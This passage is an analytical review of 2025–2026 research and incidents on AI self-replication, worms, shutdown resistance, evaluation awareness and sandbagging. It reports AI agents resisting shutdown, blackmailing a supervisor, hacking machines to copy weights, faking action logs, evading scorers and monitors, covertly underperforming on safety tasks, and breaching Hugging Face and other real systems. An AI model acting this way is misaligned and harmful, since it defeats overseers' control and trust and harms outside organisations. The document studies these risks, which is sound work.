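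*SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) proposed a common scale for such claims. It has six levels of replication, from copying a file to managing copies across many systems, and six levels of persistence, from none to surviving in a machine's hardware. The paper's five tasks go no higher than level 2 for either replication or persistence. In the hardest replication task, the agent must copy its program into a neighbouring container, an isolated environment on the same network. Eight models attempted each task once and passed in 26 of the 40 attempts.

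The SOCK agents copied only the program around the model. The containers had about one gigabyte of disk space, far too little for the weights of a frontier model, and the commercial models among the eight ran on their developers' servers throughout. Raizada and colleagues excluded buying compute because it is hard to simulate.

The headline score in SOCK is also a poor guide to ability. For each task it is:

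score = 100 × g × D × V × S × I × e^(−P)

Here g is 1 for success and at most 0.5 for partial progress. D increases with the length of the chain of copies, V with speed, and S with how few traces the agent leaves. I measures the agent's reasoning, use of tools and recovery from errors, and P increases with the computing resources used. The overall score is the geometric mean across tasks, so one or two very low results reduce it sharply. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed all five tasks and scored 7.58. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed two and scored 52.76, the same score as Gemini 2.5 Flash, which passed five. The number of tasks passed is easier to interpret, although GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 passed only two each, which suggests that something besides general ability affected the results.

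Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, put 21 models in charge of a service running on a cluster of servers and never told them to replicate. In one scenario, requests surged and the model had to bring the load back to a healthy level. In the other, an automatic process kept shutting down copies of the service and the model had to keep the service available. Each model had ten trials per scenario.

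Zhang and colleagues counted how often a model made more copies of itself than the job required. Under heavy load, Claude Sonnet 4 made only the two copies it needed per trial, while Qwen2.5-72B averaged 6.6 and made too many in every trial. When the service was under threat, Claude Sonnet 4 made too many copies in 90% of trials and Qwen2.5-72B in none. Zhang and colleagues concluded that more than half of the models had a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication.

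That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. A human administrator would also add copies of an overloaded service, and the instructions in the second scenario described the agent's primary mission as keeping the service available. Making six copies when two would be enough is wasteful, but it is weak evidence of a drive to spread. For the commercial models, each copy was another instance of a service that called the developer's model over the internet, so the agent never copied the model's weights.

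In a more informative follow-up, Zhang and colleagues forbade agents to use the cluster's resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped replicating altogether. Claude Sonnet 4 ignored the ban in all ten trials, although the paper's text describes the Claude models as complying perfectly. Adding a threat of shutdown raised the replication rate of OpenAI's o4-mini from 20% to 30%. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a sign of self-preservation, but with ten trials the increase is only one additional replication.

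### Breaking in and copying

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested hacking and self-copying in a single task. The paper comes from Palisade Research, a group that investigates dangerous abilities in AI systems. The agent started on one machine with a prompt naming a second machine to attack. It had to find a flaw in a website on the second machine, extract login details, take control of it, transfer a model's weights and the agent program to it, and start the copy. An attempt succeeded if the copy answered requests.

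The targets were deliberately vulnerable. Each had a single, easy flaw of a common type and no firewall, intrusion detection or other defences. Each also stored the login details for the whole machine where an attacker who broke into the website could find them, which real sites rarely do. All the targets had the powerful graphics processors (GPUs) that a large model needs.

Closed models such as Claude and GPT could not copy their own weights, because they had no access to them. They copied the weights of an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B, instead. The table leaves out attempts in which the model refused the task:

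| Attacking model | Weights it copied | Attempts | Working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 33% |
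| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 48 | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 31 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 25 | 0% |

The success rate of Anthropic's models rose from 6% to 81% in nine months, which is far too large a change to be chance. The gain came from moving very large files and configuring software, which was also where RepliBench had found models weakest. Better hacking doesn't explain it, because all three Claude models took control of the target in at least 97% of attempts. Opus 4 usually failed to transfer the weights. Opus 4.5 usually managed the transfer, but only six of the 26 copies it started ever answered a request. Opus 4.6 got 29 of 34 copies working.

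Neither company changed its major version number during this period, so by that count replication on easy targets went from rare to routine within a single generation. Progress was also uneven between releases, as GPT-5.1 did no better than GPT-5.

Results for open-weight models are harder to compare with those for closed models. Qwen3.6-27B matched GPT-5.4's 33%, but it used a different scaffold, in which one agent broke in and handed the copying to a second agent. With Qwen3.5-122B, half of the break-ins failed at that handover because the second agent never started. Refusals also affected the results. GPT-5.4 refused 46 of its 82 attempts, but anyone can train refusals out of an open-weight model.

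Air and colleagues then tested whether a copy could make further copies. They rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India and gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on the Canadian machine. It broke into the American machine, installed itself there and passed on the prompt. The new copy did the same to the Finnish machine, and the copy there did the same to the Indian one. Each break-in used a different flaw. The chain took 2 hours 41 minutes, with no human help. The researchers had prepared the route by making each machine's settings point to the next target.

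The chain is a single demonstration, so it doesn't show how often such a chain would succeed. In separate tests with Qwen3.5-122B, the first, second and third steps succeeded 19%, 9% and 6% of the time, with each later step starting from a copy that already worked. Multiplying these rates gives about a one in a thousand chance of three successes in a row.

Low rates would not necessarily stop an outbreak, because a copy that fails against one target can try another. Epidemiologists use a reproduction number for the same problem:

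R = n × p

Here, n is the number of suitable targets a copy attacks before someone removes it, and p is the chance that an attack produces another working copy. The population of copies grows if R = np is above 1. At Qwen3.6-27B's success rate of 33%, each copy would need to attack just over three suitable targets. If real defences cut p to 0.1%, it would need to attack more than a thousand. Air and colleagues measured p only for very easy targets and did not measure n. They suspect that the main obstacle outside the laboratory is finding internet-reachable servers that have suitable GPUs and are weak enough for an open-weight model to break into.

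### Worms that run on stolen machines

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring both numbers across a whole network. They built a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next, around an open-weight model small enough for a single GPU. They seeded an isolated network of 33 machines with common weaknesses, released the worm on it, and let it run for seven days. They repeated this 15 times.

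On average, the worm took control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 62% of the network. The longest chains contained seven successive copies. The worm worked out an attack for each machine, whereas an ordinary worm carries a fixed list of exploits and stops spreading when owners patch those flaws. It used public security notices to exploit three flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended.

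Only machines with a GPU received the model. Smaller devices received the agent program and sent requests to an infected machine that could run the model. This makes the shortage of GPUs less of an obstacle, because one powerful machine can direct attacks from many weak ones. It also means the count of 20.4 machines includes many copies that would stop working if they lost contact with the model.

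The results depended heavily on the scaffold, which supplied knowledge of specific techniques when the model needed it. Guan and colleagues think small models already make good enough decisions and mostly lack this knowledge. In earlier studies, researchers had dismissed such models as too weak to pose a serious replication threat. If Guan and colleagues are right, forecasts based on counting model generations could predict the threat too late, because a better scaffold could make an existing model dangerous.

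The commentary *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) accepts the experiment as strong evidence that a worm can adapt, but finds less evidence that it could operate covertly. It notes that the network was deliberately vulnerable and that defenders could still stop the spread by dividing networks into sections, cancelling stolen logins, isolating infected machines and installing patches. These are fair limits on the result. The defences work against any worm, but many organisations apply them slowly.

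Anthropic tested whether a worm could run without powerful hardware. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) found that a model with nine billion parameters could get itself or a similar model running on eight of nine types of hardware. The researchers also split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes, where it produced 0.39 tokens per second. At that speed, writing 100,000 tokens would take about three days, so an attack that needs long reasoning would be very slow.

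In a third experiment, Zhou and Freeman used eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. Of the open-weight models they tested, only GLM-5.2 completed the full copying cycle, and it reached all eight machines in four of five trials. If small models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect one to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, though they call this a rough estimate.

The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) collects outside experts' responses to the company's warning. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, wrote that the experiments involved no self-replication, no hacking and no agency, and that Anthropic had engineered the set-up to succeed. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv made similar criticisms. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, took the post more favourably, as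 a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

Kurtzer is largely right about the third experiment. The imitation devices had an open connection that required no login, so there was little to hack, and the model directing the copying ran on a separate server because the devices were too small to run it. Zhou and Freeman acknowledge both limits. The objection applies much less to replication research as a whole. Palisade's copies ran on the machines they had broken into, and so did the models that directed the Toronto-led worm. Both experiments had easy targets, but they did involve hacking and self-replication.

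### The steps nobody has demonstrated

The newest closed models Palisade tested were Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both older than Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra. The newer models are much better at hacking. That would make little difference on targets that Opus 4.6 already broke into almost every time, but it could make a large difference on harder ones. Developers now have less reason to publish replication scores. As Air and colleagues point out, OpenAI moved autonomous replication from a tracked category to a research category in 2025, so a high score no longer delays its releases.

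No model in these experiments stole the guarded weights of a frontier system. The models tested in RepliBench could copy weights past simple security but struggled with realistic defences, and later experiments avoided the problem by using weights that anyone can download. A closed model could spread an open-weight model in its place, as Opus 4.6 did when instructed. That may be good enough for a criminal who wants a working worm, but it would not preserve Opus 4.6, because the new machine would be running a different and probably weaker model. A human thief or a dishonest employee could also take a closed model's weights, and the model would then face obstacles similar to those an open-weight model faces.

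No experiment has shown that a model can pay for large amounts of compute, either. At the prices Air and colleagues quote, renting two GPUs for Qwen3.5-122B costs $5 to $8 an hour, or roughly $3,600 to $5,800 a month for one copy. A frontier model would probably need more hardware. In RepliBench, models sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money, but none passed the identity check. AISI expected better image generation to help with that check, so current models may not fail it as the 2025 models did. None of the experiments required a model to earn real money and use it to keep its servers running. A model on stolen machines would not have to pay rent, but the owners could take the machines back.

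Surviving active removal may be the hardest step to test. Palisade stopped its chain after three copies. Guan and colleagues deliberately gave their worm no way to cover its tracks and left out improvements that would have helped it hide. A large model is also easy to notice. Qwen3.5-122B's weights take up about 119 gigabytes, and moving and running them produces unusual network traffic and heavy GPU use. At companies that run their own AI systems, such activity is routine and could go unnoticed.

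Each copy in Palisade's experiments took 30 to 60 minutes to make. Companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 security report that Air and colleagues cite. In that time, a copy could make at least 240 successive attempts if it could find enough targets. But the ten-day figure comes from human intruders, who usually try to be quiet, and a worm that moves more than 100 gigabytes at a time might be found much sooner. A convincing test of persistence would need a security team trying to remove every copy, and would need to run until either the team or the model had clearly won.

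## Experiments on whether models resist shutdown

Since 2025, researchers have also tested whether a model resists an imminent shutdown that is revealed partway through an ordinary task. Small changes in wording often affected the results more than changing the model did.

### Why inclination need not rise with ability

Models tend to become more capable with each release because developers train for ability. Their inclination to resist shutdown may not follow the same trend, because it depends on what training rewards and penalises, what instructions the model gets, and how it interprets its situation. Developers can also train against a bad tendency once they find it.

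In Zhang and colleagues' server experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen2.5-72B both copied themselves in every trial under heavy load, so a test of ability would have ranked them equal. However, only Qwen made more copies than the job required.

There is a theoretical argument that inclination should grow with ability. Philosophers call it instrumental convergence, and Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out the version by Nick Bostrom in three steps:

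1. For a wide range of goals, a system has a better chance of achieving its goal if it keeps itself in existence.
2. Systems with such goals are therefore likely to pursue self-preservation.
3. Avoiding shutdown is one form of self-preservation, so they are likely to avoid shutdown.

If this is right, a better planner should resist more often, because it is more likely to recognise that it can't finish a job after being switched off. Thorstad objects to the inference from the first step to the second. A system may have several goals, including respecting what people want. Staying on would then help with some goals and violate another, and nobody can predict the outcome without knowing the goals and their relative weights. The argument is a good reason to run experiments, but we can't use it to predict how often a given model will resist, or whether its successor will resist more.

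### A maths test with a shutdown script

Palisade Research, which also ran the hacking and self-copying tests, built the most thorough of these experiments. According to Thorstad, Palisade asked 13 leading models to solve a list of maths problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, the model learned that running the command again would start a script to shut it down. Palisade counted the model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

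The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. That looks like evidence that resistance grows with ability, but the rates changed drastically when Palisade changed the prompt:

- When Palisade told the models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3. Grok 4 still resisted in 72% of runs.
- When Palisade made clear that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, Grok 4's rate was 67%.
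- When Palisade gave the shutdown instruction priority over "literally any other instruction", Grok 4's rate was 2%.

One added instruction made the difference between GPT-5 resisting shutdown most of the time and never resisting, which is nearly the largest difference a test like this can measure. The model's abilities were the same in both cases, so counting model generations could not have predicted the change.

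Google DeepMind's interpretability team then clarified the instructions further for three leading models. The resistance disappeared completely when the team told the models that they could allow the shutdown by continuing to ask for the next task. It also disappeared when the team told them that the operators were shutting them down to wipe them and install a more capable system. If the models had been trying to survive, learning that they would be permanently deleted should have made them resist more.

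A replication on the blog of BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, produced the same result with OpenAI's o4-mini. Given clarified instructions, the model acknowledged the shutdown warning, stopped working and did not try to inspect the script. The replication tested one model in one environment, so it can't rule out resistance elsewhere.

In February 2026, Palisade Research reported a version of the experiment in which a language model controlled a robot. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown made resistance less common in simulated trials but did not eliminate it. This result and Grok 4's 72% are the best evidence that a plain instruction isn't always enough to prevent resistance.

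Thorstad thinks the evidence for a general problem is weak because the experiment used a single maths task, the task involved no serious harm, and most of the resistance that remained after models were told to comply with shutdown came from one of the 13 models. These objections are fair, but the last applies only when models are given that instruction. Without it, three models from two developers kept working past an announced shutdown about nine times in ten, and people who deploy AI agents don't always think to tell them that shutdown takes priority over the task.

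### Blackmail in a fictional office

*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025), an Anthropic study, gave models an opportunity to resist shutdown through blackmail. Each model handled email for an invented company, and the messages revealed that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. Without being told to protect itself, Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

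Blackmail was most common in a version where the model had an assigned goal that its replacement would not share. In that version, Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 96% of runs and GPT-4.1 in 80%. Instructions not to use personal information as leverage made blackmail much less common but did not eliminate it. Some models still chose blackmail in another version, where the replacement would pursue the same goal and shutdown therefore did not threaten that goal.

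That last variation is harder to explain as a model just trying to finish its work. But Anthropic had designed the scenario to make blackmail the obvious move, with a secret, a deadline and few other ways to stop the shutdown, so we can't infer from the 96% rate how often a model would threaten anyone in an ordinary office.

A third design tested whether models would protect another model rather than themselves. Fortune (2026) reported on a working paper from UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz in which researchers gave seven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, a task that would lead to another AI model being shut down. All seven acted to protect the other model. The researchers describe deception, disabled shutdown mechanisms and copied weights. This finding doesn't establish how often each model acted this way.

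### Survival, persistence or role-play

Researchers have offered three explanations for these results, and they lead to different forecasts.

A drive to survive would be the most worrying explanation for resistance. It should produce resistance even when no task is at stake, and stronger resistance when deletion is permanent. The maths experiment is evidence against such a drive, since resistance disappeared when DeepMind's team told the models they would be wiped. The best evidence for it comes from the blackmail runs in which the replacement shared the model's goals, though a model could also have learned from fiction and news stories that a threatened AI fights back.

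Task persistence fits the maths experiment much better. Palisade Research itself thinks that current training produces models that "go hard" at tasks, which makes them harder to interrupt. On this view, a model treats the shutdown script as an obstacle to reaching the next question, and stops doing so once the instructions put shutdown first. Thorstad similarly argues that Palisade told the models to finish a task and gave them no reason to think shutdown would do anything except interrupt it.

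Role-play is the most natural reading of some of the blackmail results. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other*, an essay on how models respond to being judged, quotes work by DeepMind's interpretability team on a similar scenario. In one reasoning trace, Gemini called the scenario "a classic puzzle setup" whose solution was "undeniably" blackmail. Gemini took more unethical actions when it interpreted a scenario as a puzzle or a test of skill. Role-play may explain much of Gemini's behaviour, but it is a poor explanation for Claude Opus 4's. In the study by Lynch and colleagues, Claude chose blackmail in 55% of runs where it stated that the situation was real and in about 7% where it stated that it was a test.

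In the Berkeley and Santa Cruz experiments, models protected another model at the expense of their assigned task, although they were not at risk themselves. Neither self-preservation nor task persistence explains this behavior. The models may have been imitating human loyalty or responding to cues in how the researchers described the other model.

No single explanation covers all three designs. Task persistence, in which a model resists shutdown to finish its work, has the strongest support because researchers changed the instructions directly and resistance fell as expected. An operator who can't stop an agent has the same immediate problem whether the agent is protecting itself or its work, but the cause affects what to expect from later models. Developers can reduce task persistence by training models to respect limits, as OpenAI appears to have done between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra,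 while a drive to survive might remain hidden through the same training.

### From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra

In OpenAI's honeypot test, GPT-5.6 Sol often attacked off-limits infrastructure and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is the clearest example of models becoming less inclined to misbehave as their ability rose. OpenAI had planted a second copy of the hidden string there, and stealing it was about as hard as solving one of the easier ExploitGym problems. A model that had repeatedly failed at its assigned problem therefore had an achievable but improper alternative.

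OpenAI has published three different figures for Sol. It first reported 56%, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 55.4% for substantial attacks at the highest reasoning effort, and the launch announcement gives 48% for going beyond the authorised target. All three accounts give zero for Astra, so the discrepancy hardly affects the comparison. Astra solved the assigned problem properly in 1.3% of runs and failed the rest without taking the shortcut.

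Sol exceeded the scope of its task, but this was not self-preservation, because attacking the planted service would not have kept Sol running. The test is still relevant if task persistence explains most shutdown resistance, because a model that ignores limits in order to finish a puzzle may also resist shutdown for the same reason.

The system card compares the two models on several related behaviours. Apollo Research, an independent group that tests models for deception, ran the data-labelling test, and OpenAI ran the others:

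| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked an off-limits service during a very hard hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions found on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Tried to get past an automatic reviewer that had refused an action | 5% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Falsified data labels in a simulated study of model welfare | 36% | 0.17% |
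| Took a seriously objectionable action in simulated coding work at OpenAI | 0.135% | 0.063% |

Astra did better on every measure, and OpenAI built the reviewer and warnings tests after it had finished training the model, so Astra could not have been trained on them. OpenAI also states that it did not create honeypots in training to match its test, although its training does penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in general. The improvement therefore seems to carry over to new situations, though it is much smaller in some of them. In simulated coding work, the setting closest to everyday use, serious violations fell by only about half.

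OpenAI's monitor has a separate, higher level for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. Neither model triggered it in 54,218 simulated tasks. If the monitor catches every such case, the true rate is below about one in 18,000, with 95% confidence. But the tasks were ordinary engineering jobs that posed little threat to a model's continued operation. None of the alignment tests in the card involves Astra itself facing shutdown.

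AISI's tests of Astra were less reassuring. AISI gave the model simulated hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra went outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to slip malicious code into someone else's software project. As in the maths experiment, clearer instructions nearly eliminated the behaviour. When they ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra went outside the exercise in two of 500 runs. AISI examined a subset of runs and found that Astra had considered the limits of its task in all of them, so it had not simply overlooked those limits.

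Anthropic's recent models don't show a steady trend either. In June 2026, Anthropic described Mythos 5 as roughly comparable to the older Opus 4.8 in its alignment tests. In July, it reported that Opus 5 had the best results so far on its automated behavioural audit. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the estimated risk of misalignment causing catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. It kept the rating at "low" for Mythos 5.2 in November, and Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) tentatively agrees.

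These ratings cover misaligned behaviour in general, so they don't measure how often models resist shutdown. They also combine how a model tends to behave with its opportunities to do harm. A rating can therefore rise because the company has learned something new about earlier models, even if the latest one behaves no worse.

### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness may be a particular problem for shutdown tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural suite. The share rose sharply in scenarios about shutdown resistance, so the results from those scenarios are among the least trustworthy in the suite.

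Evaluation awareness has grown with newer models. Anthropic's investigators use tools that read a model's internal states to judge whether it treats a situation as a test and lets that affect a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this happened in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Apollo found that OpenAI's Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41% of samples, compared with 28% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

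A simple formula shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model recognises a fraction q of tests. It misbehaves at rate a when it recognises the test and at rate b when it doesn't:

observed rate = q × a + (1 − q) × b

If a and b are equal, recognising a test does not distort the measurement. Cheema complains that Anthropic reports how often Mythos 5.2 recognises tests but gives little or no estimate of how this recognition changes the model's behaviour.

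*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on a task with a tempting shortcut. When the prompt included a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. If a model like Fable 5.2 recognised 80% of tests, and cheated on 7% of those and 34% of the rest, testers would observe a cheating rate of about 12%. The rate in real use could be 34%, almost three times as high. The experiment took only a couple of days and used one environment, so this example illustrates the size of the possible error rather than estimating it.

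Models don't always behave better when they recognise a test, as Gemini's response to the blackmail puzzle shows. AISI had a similar worry about Astra, which often considered that its hacking exercise might be simulated. If Astra attacked outside targets only when it correctly judged them to be fake, the 60 violations would exaggerate the danger, so evaluation awareness makes bad results harder to interpret as well as good ones.

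Recognising the tests can't easily explain all of Astra's improvement. To score zero in the honeypot test only by behaving well when it thought it was being observed, Astra would have had to recognise almost every run as a test. In the simulated coding work, OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had expressed awareness of a test, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious violations than Sol. This check relies on the models' written reasoning, so it would miss cases where a model recognised a test but didn't mention it.

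*Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026) describes a case that would defeat such checks. A model with hidden aims might behave well unless it was certain that it was in real use, so it wouldn't need to recognise any particular test. No experiment described here shows that a current model follows this strategy, but a perfect record on shutdown tests would not rule it out.

### When a model does worse on purpose

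Deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, can make tests of a model's abilities unreliable, as well as tests of its inclinations. A model that held back on a replication task would appear less able to survive outside its developer's servers than it is. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra acknowledges that it is harder to monitor than Sol. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, quotes OpenAI as admitting that the company would probably fail to catch covert sandbagging. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, was already "very worried" that Astra was underperforming on safety tasks it didn't like.

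In November 2026, OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* reported that Astra did worse work on tasks framed as safety research than on matched tasks framed as improving AI capabilities, and did not disclose the difference. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. OpenAI associated the drop with Astra's ethical doubts about the work, but did not find the exact cause.

Astra underperformed for ethical reasons rather than to preserve itself, since nobody was threatening to switch it off. But researchers increasingly use models to help build and run safety tests, and poor work that looks like honest effort could leave a shutdown experiment with flaws its designers never notice.

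The finding also shows how easily a test that finds no sabotage can mislead. Before Astra's release, AISI looked for unprompted sabotage of safety research inside a simulated AI company and found none. Two months later, OpenAI used different tasks in the same general area and found covert underperformance. Both results can be correct, because each describes a model's behaviour in one set of situations.

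Between Sol and Astra, attacks on off-limits services in the honeypot fell from about half of runs to none, while covert underperformance on the safety research tasks went from almost undetectable to measurable. A forecaster's view of whether one more generation makes models safer would therefore depend on which test they tracked. Estimating how many generations remain before models resist shutdown would require running the same shutdown test with the same instructions on a series of releases, and measuring whether each model recognised the test.

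## What models and attackers have done on live systems

In 2026, several tests of AI models reached the systems of real companies, and criminals and state-backed groups were also using AI agents in attacks. Like case reports in medicine, these incidents show what can happen, but not how often. The details that matter most are what the testers told the model, how far it got, whether it hid its actions, and whether it was protecting itself or only trying to finish a task.

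### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and did not intend to release it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5% of the agents involved. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, carried out the investigation at OpenAI's offices. GPT-6 Astra was not involved in the break-in.

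OpenAI had given the agents ExploitGym tasks and meant to keep them isolated from the internet and from each other. Their instructions were to exploit one specified flaw in each target, with a warning that any other approach would fail. Some of the tasks were impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other came from that group.

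Agents that were stuck began looking for ways to cheat. They left messages for each other on an internal service that supplied software packages, and also found a way to reach the internet through it. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Within four hours the agents had a general method for producing the correct answer to any task, so they did not need Hugging Face to find the answers, according to Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that an automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the answer. METR sampled 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak. About 60 were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, and about 30 were mainly looking for solutions or records of other attempts. OpenAI's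 version of the scorer did not check how agents obtained their answers, so the break-in could not have raised their scores.

The agents ran commands on 41 production servers at Hugging Face, downloaded four private code repositories, and gained administrator-level access to part of the company's computing infrastructure, OpenAI reported. They went from controlling one server to having high-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described the intruder as an autonomous system of AI agents. Four days later, OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own tests. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with the models and datasets it hosts for the public.

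The Hugging Face intrusion is the closest live counterpart to the whole-attack condition in OpenAI's definition of Critical, and the models responsible came before GPT-6 Astra. The agents planned and carried out the intrusion themselves, and nobody had directed them towards Hugging Face. Epoch AI counted at least three previously unknown flaws among those they used. It argued that this ability should not have been a surprise, because benchmark results had already indicated it. But hundreds of agents pooled their discoveries, while the usual tests measure one agent or a small team. The agents also started with login details that users had accidentally left in public, and the incident doesn't establish how Hugging Face's defences compare with the hardened targets in OpenAI's definition.

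The agents put a great deal of effort into concealment, mostly to fool the scorer. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined, in which an agent had faked part of the record of its actions. All the fakes it found were small trials and easy to spot. Agents also often tried to bypass automatic security checks. They rarely reasoned about deceiving people, although one submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. Only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none did. METR had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, and it could not rule out that the model had played down deception, since the model had also taken part in the attack.

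Some news coverage described the models as having gone rogue. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) argues that this shifts blame away from the people who switched off safeguards and failed to isolate the test. The objection has merit, because an alert on 27 June led OpenAI's staff to the agents' message board, and they let the evaluation continue. OpenAI also found that its monitor of models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach if it had been running on these tests.

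However, OpenAI's instructions ruled out other approaches, and agents repeatedly acknowledged that Hugging Face was off limits. One reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was out of scope, but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore go too far when they write that the models did what OpenAI had instructed.

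After the incident, OpenAI paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks while it made its training systems more secure. It held back larger reinforcement-learning runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August. OpenAI also measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tests. As in the shutdown experiments, the model's behaviour depended heavily on the conditions, and the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when it worked with the instructions and scaffold of the public ChatGPT product.

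### AISI's evaluation in July

AISI had its own incident less than two weeks later, while comparing two cyber ranges by running seven models on them in a total of 122 attempts. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in ten of those attempts, between 25 and 28 July. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

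Unlike OpenAI, AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. It told them to solve the range but did not forbid them to use the internet against outsiders or to deceive people. In some attempts, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it could not succeed without going beyond the intended task. This mistake explains only part of the behaviour, because agents sometimes did the same when they had everything they needed for a legitimate solution.

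In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, then invented several identities and used them to press one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It was hiding its actions from people, which METR rarely saw at Hugging Face.

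The attempt failed because a human reviewer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant. AISI is also unsure how far the agent believed the scenario was fictional.

AISI's explanation of its mistake is relevant to forecasting. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier model generations, and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable. It had also not realised that models with alignment training needed explicit instructions to leave outsiders alone. Its later tests of Astra suggest that such instructions help.

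### The cases at Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) names the testing partner as Irregular, the company behind FrontierCyber. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the test environment connected to the internet.

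The models had worse information than OpenAI's agents. Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation without internet access, according to Tarre (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*. Any system they reached could therefore have looked like part of the exercise, at least at first. IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* describes how far each model went:

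- Claude Opus 4.7 obtained login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. It carried on after recognising that the system was real.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded during the hour it was available.
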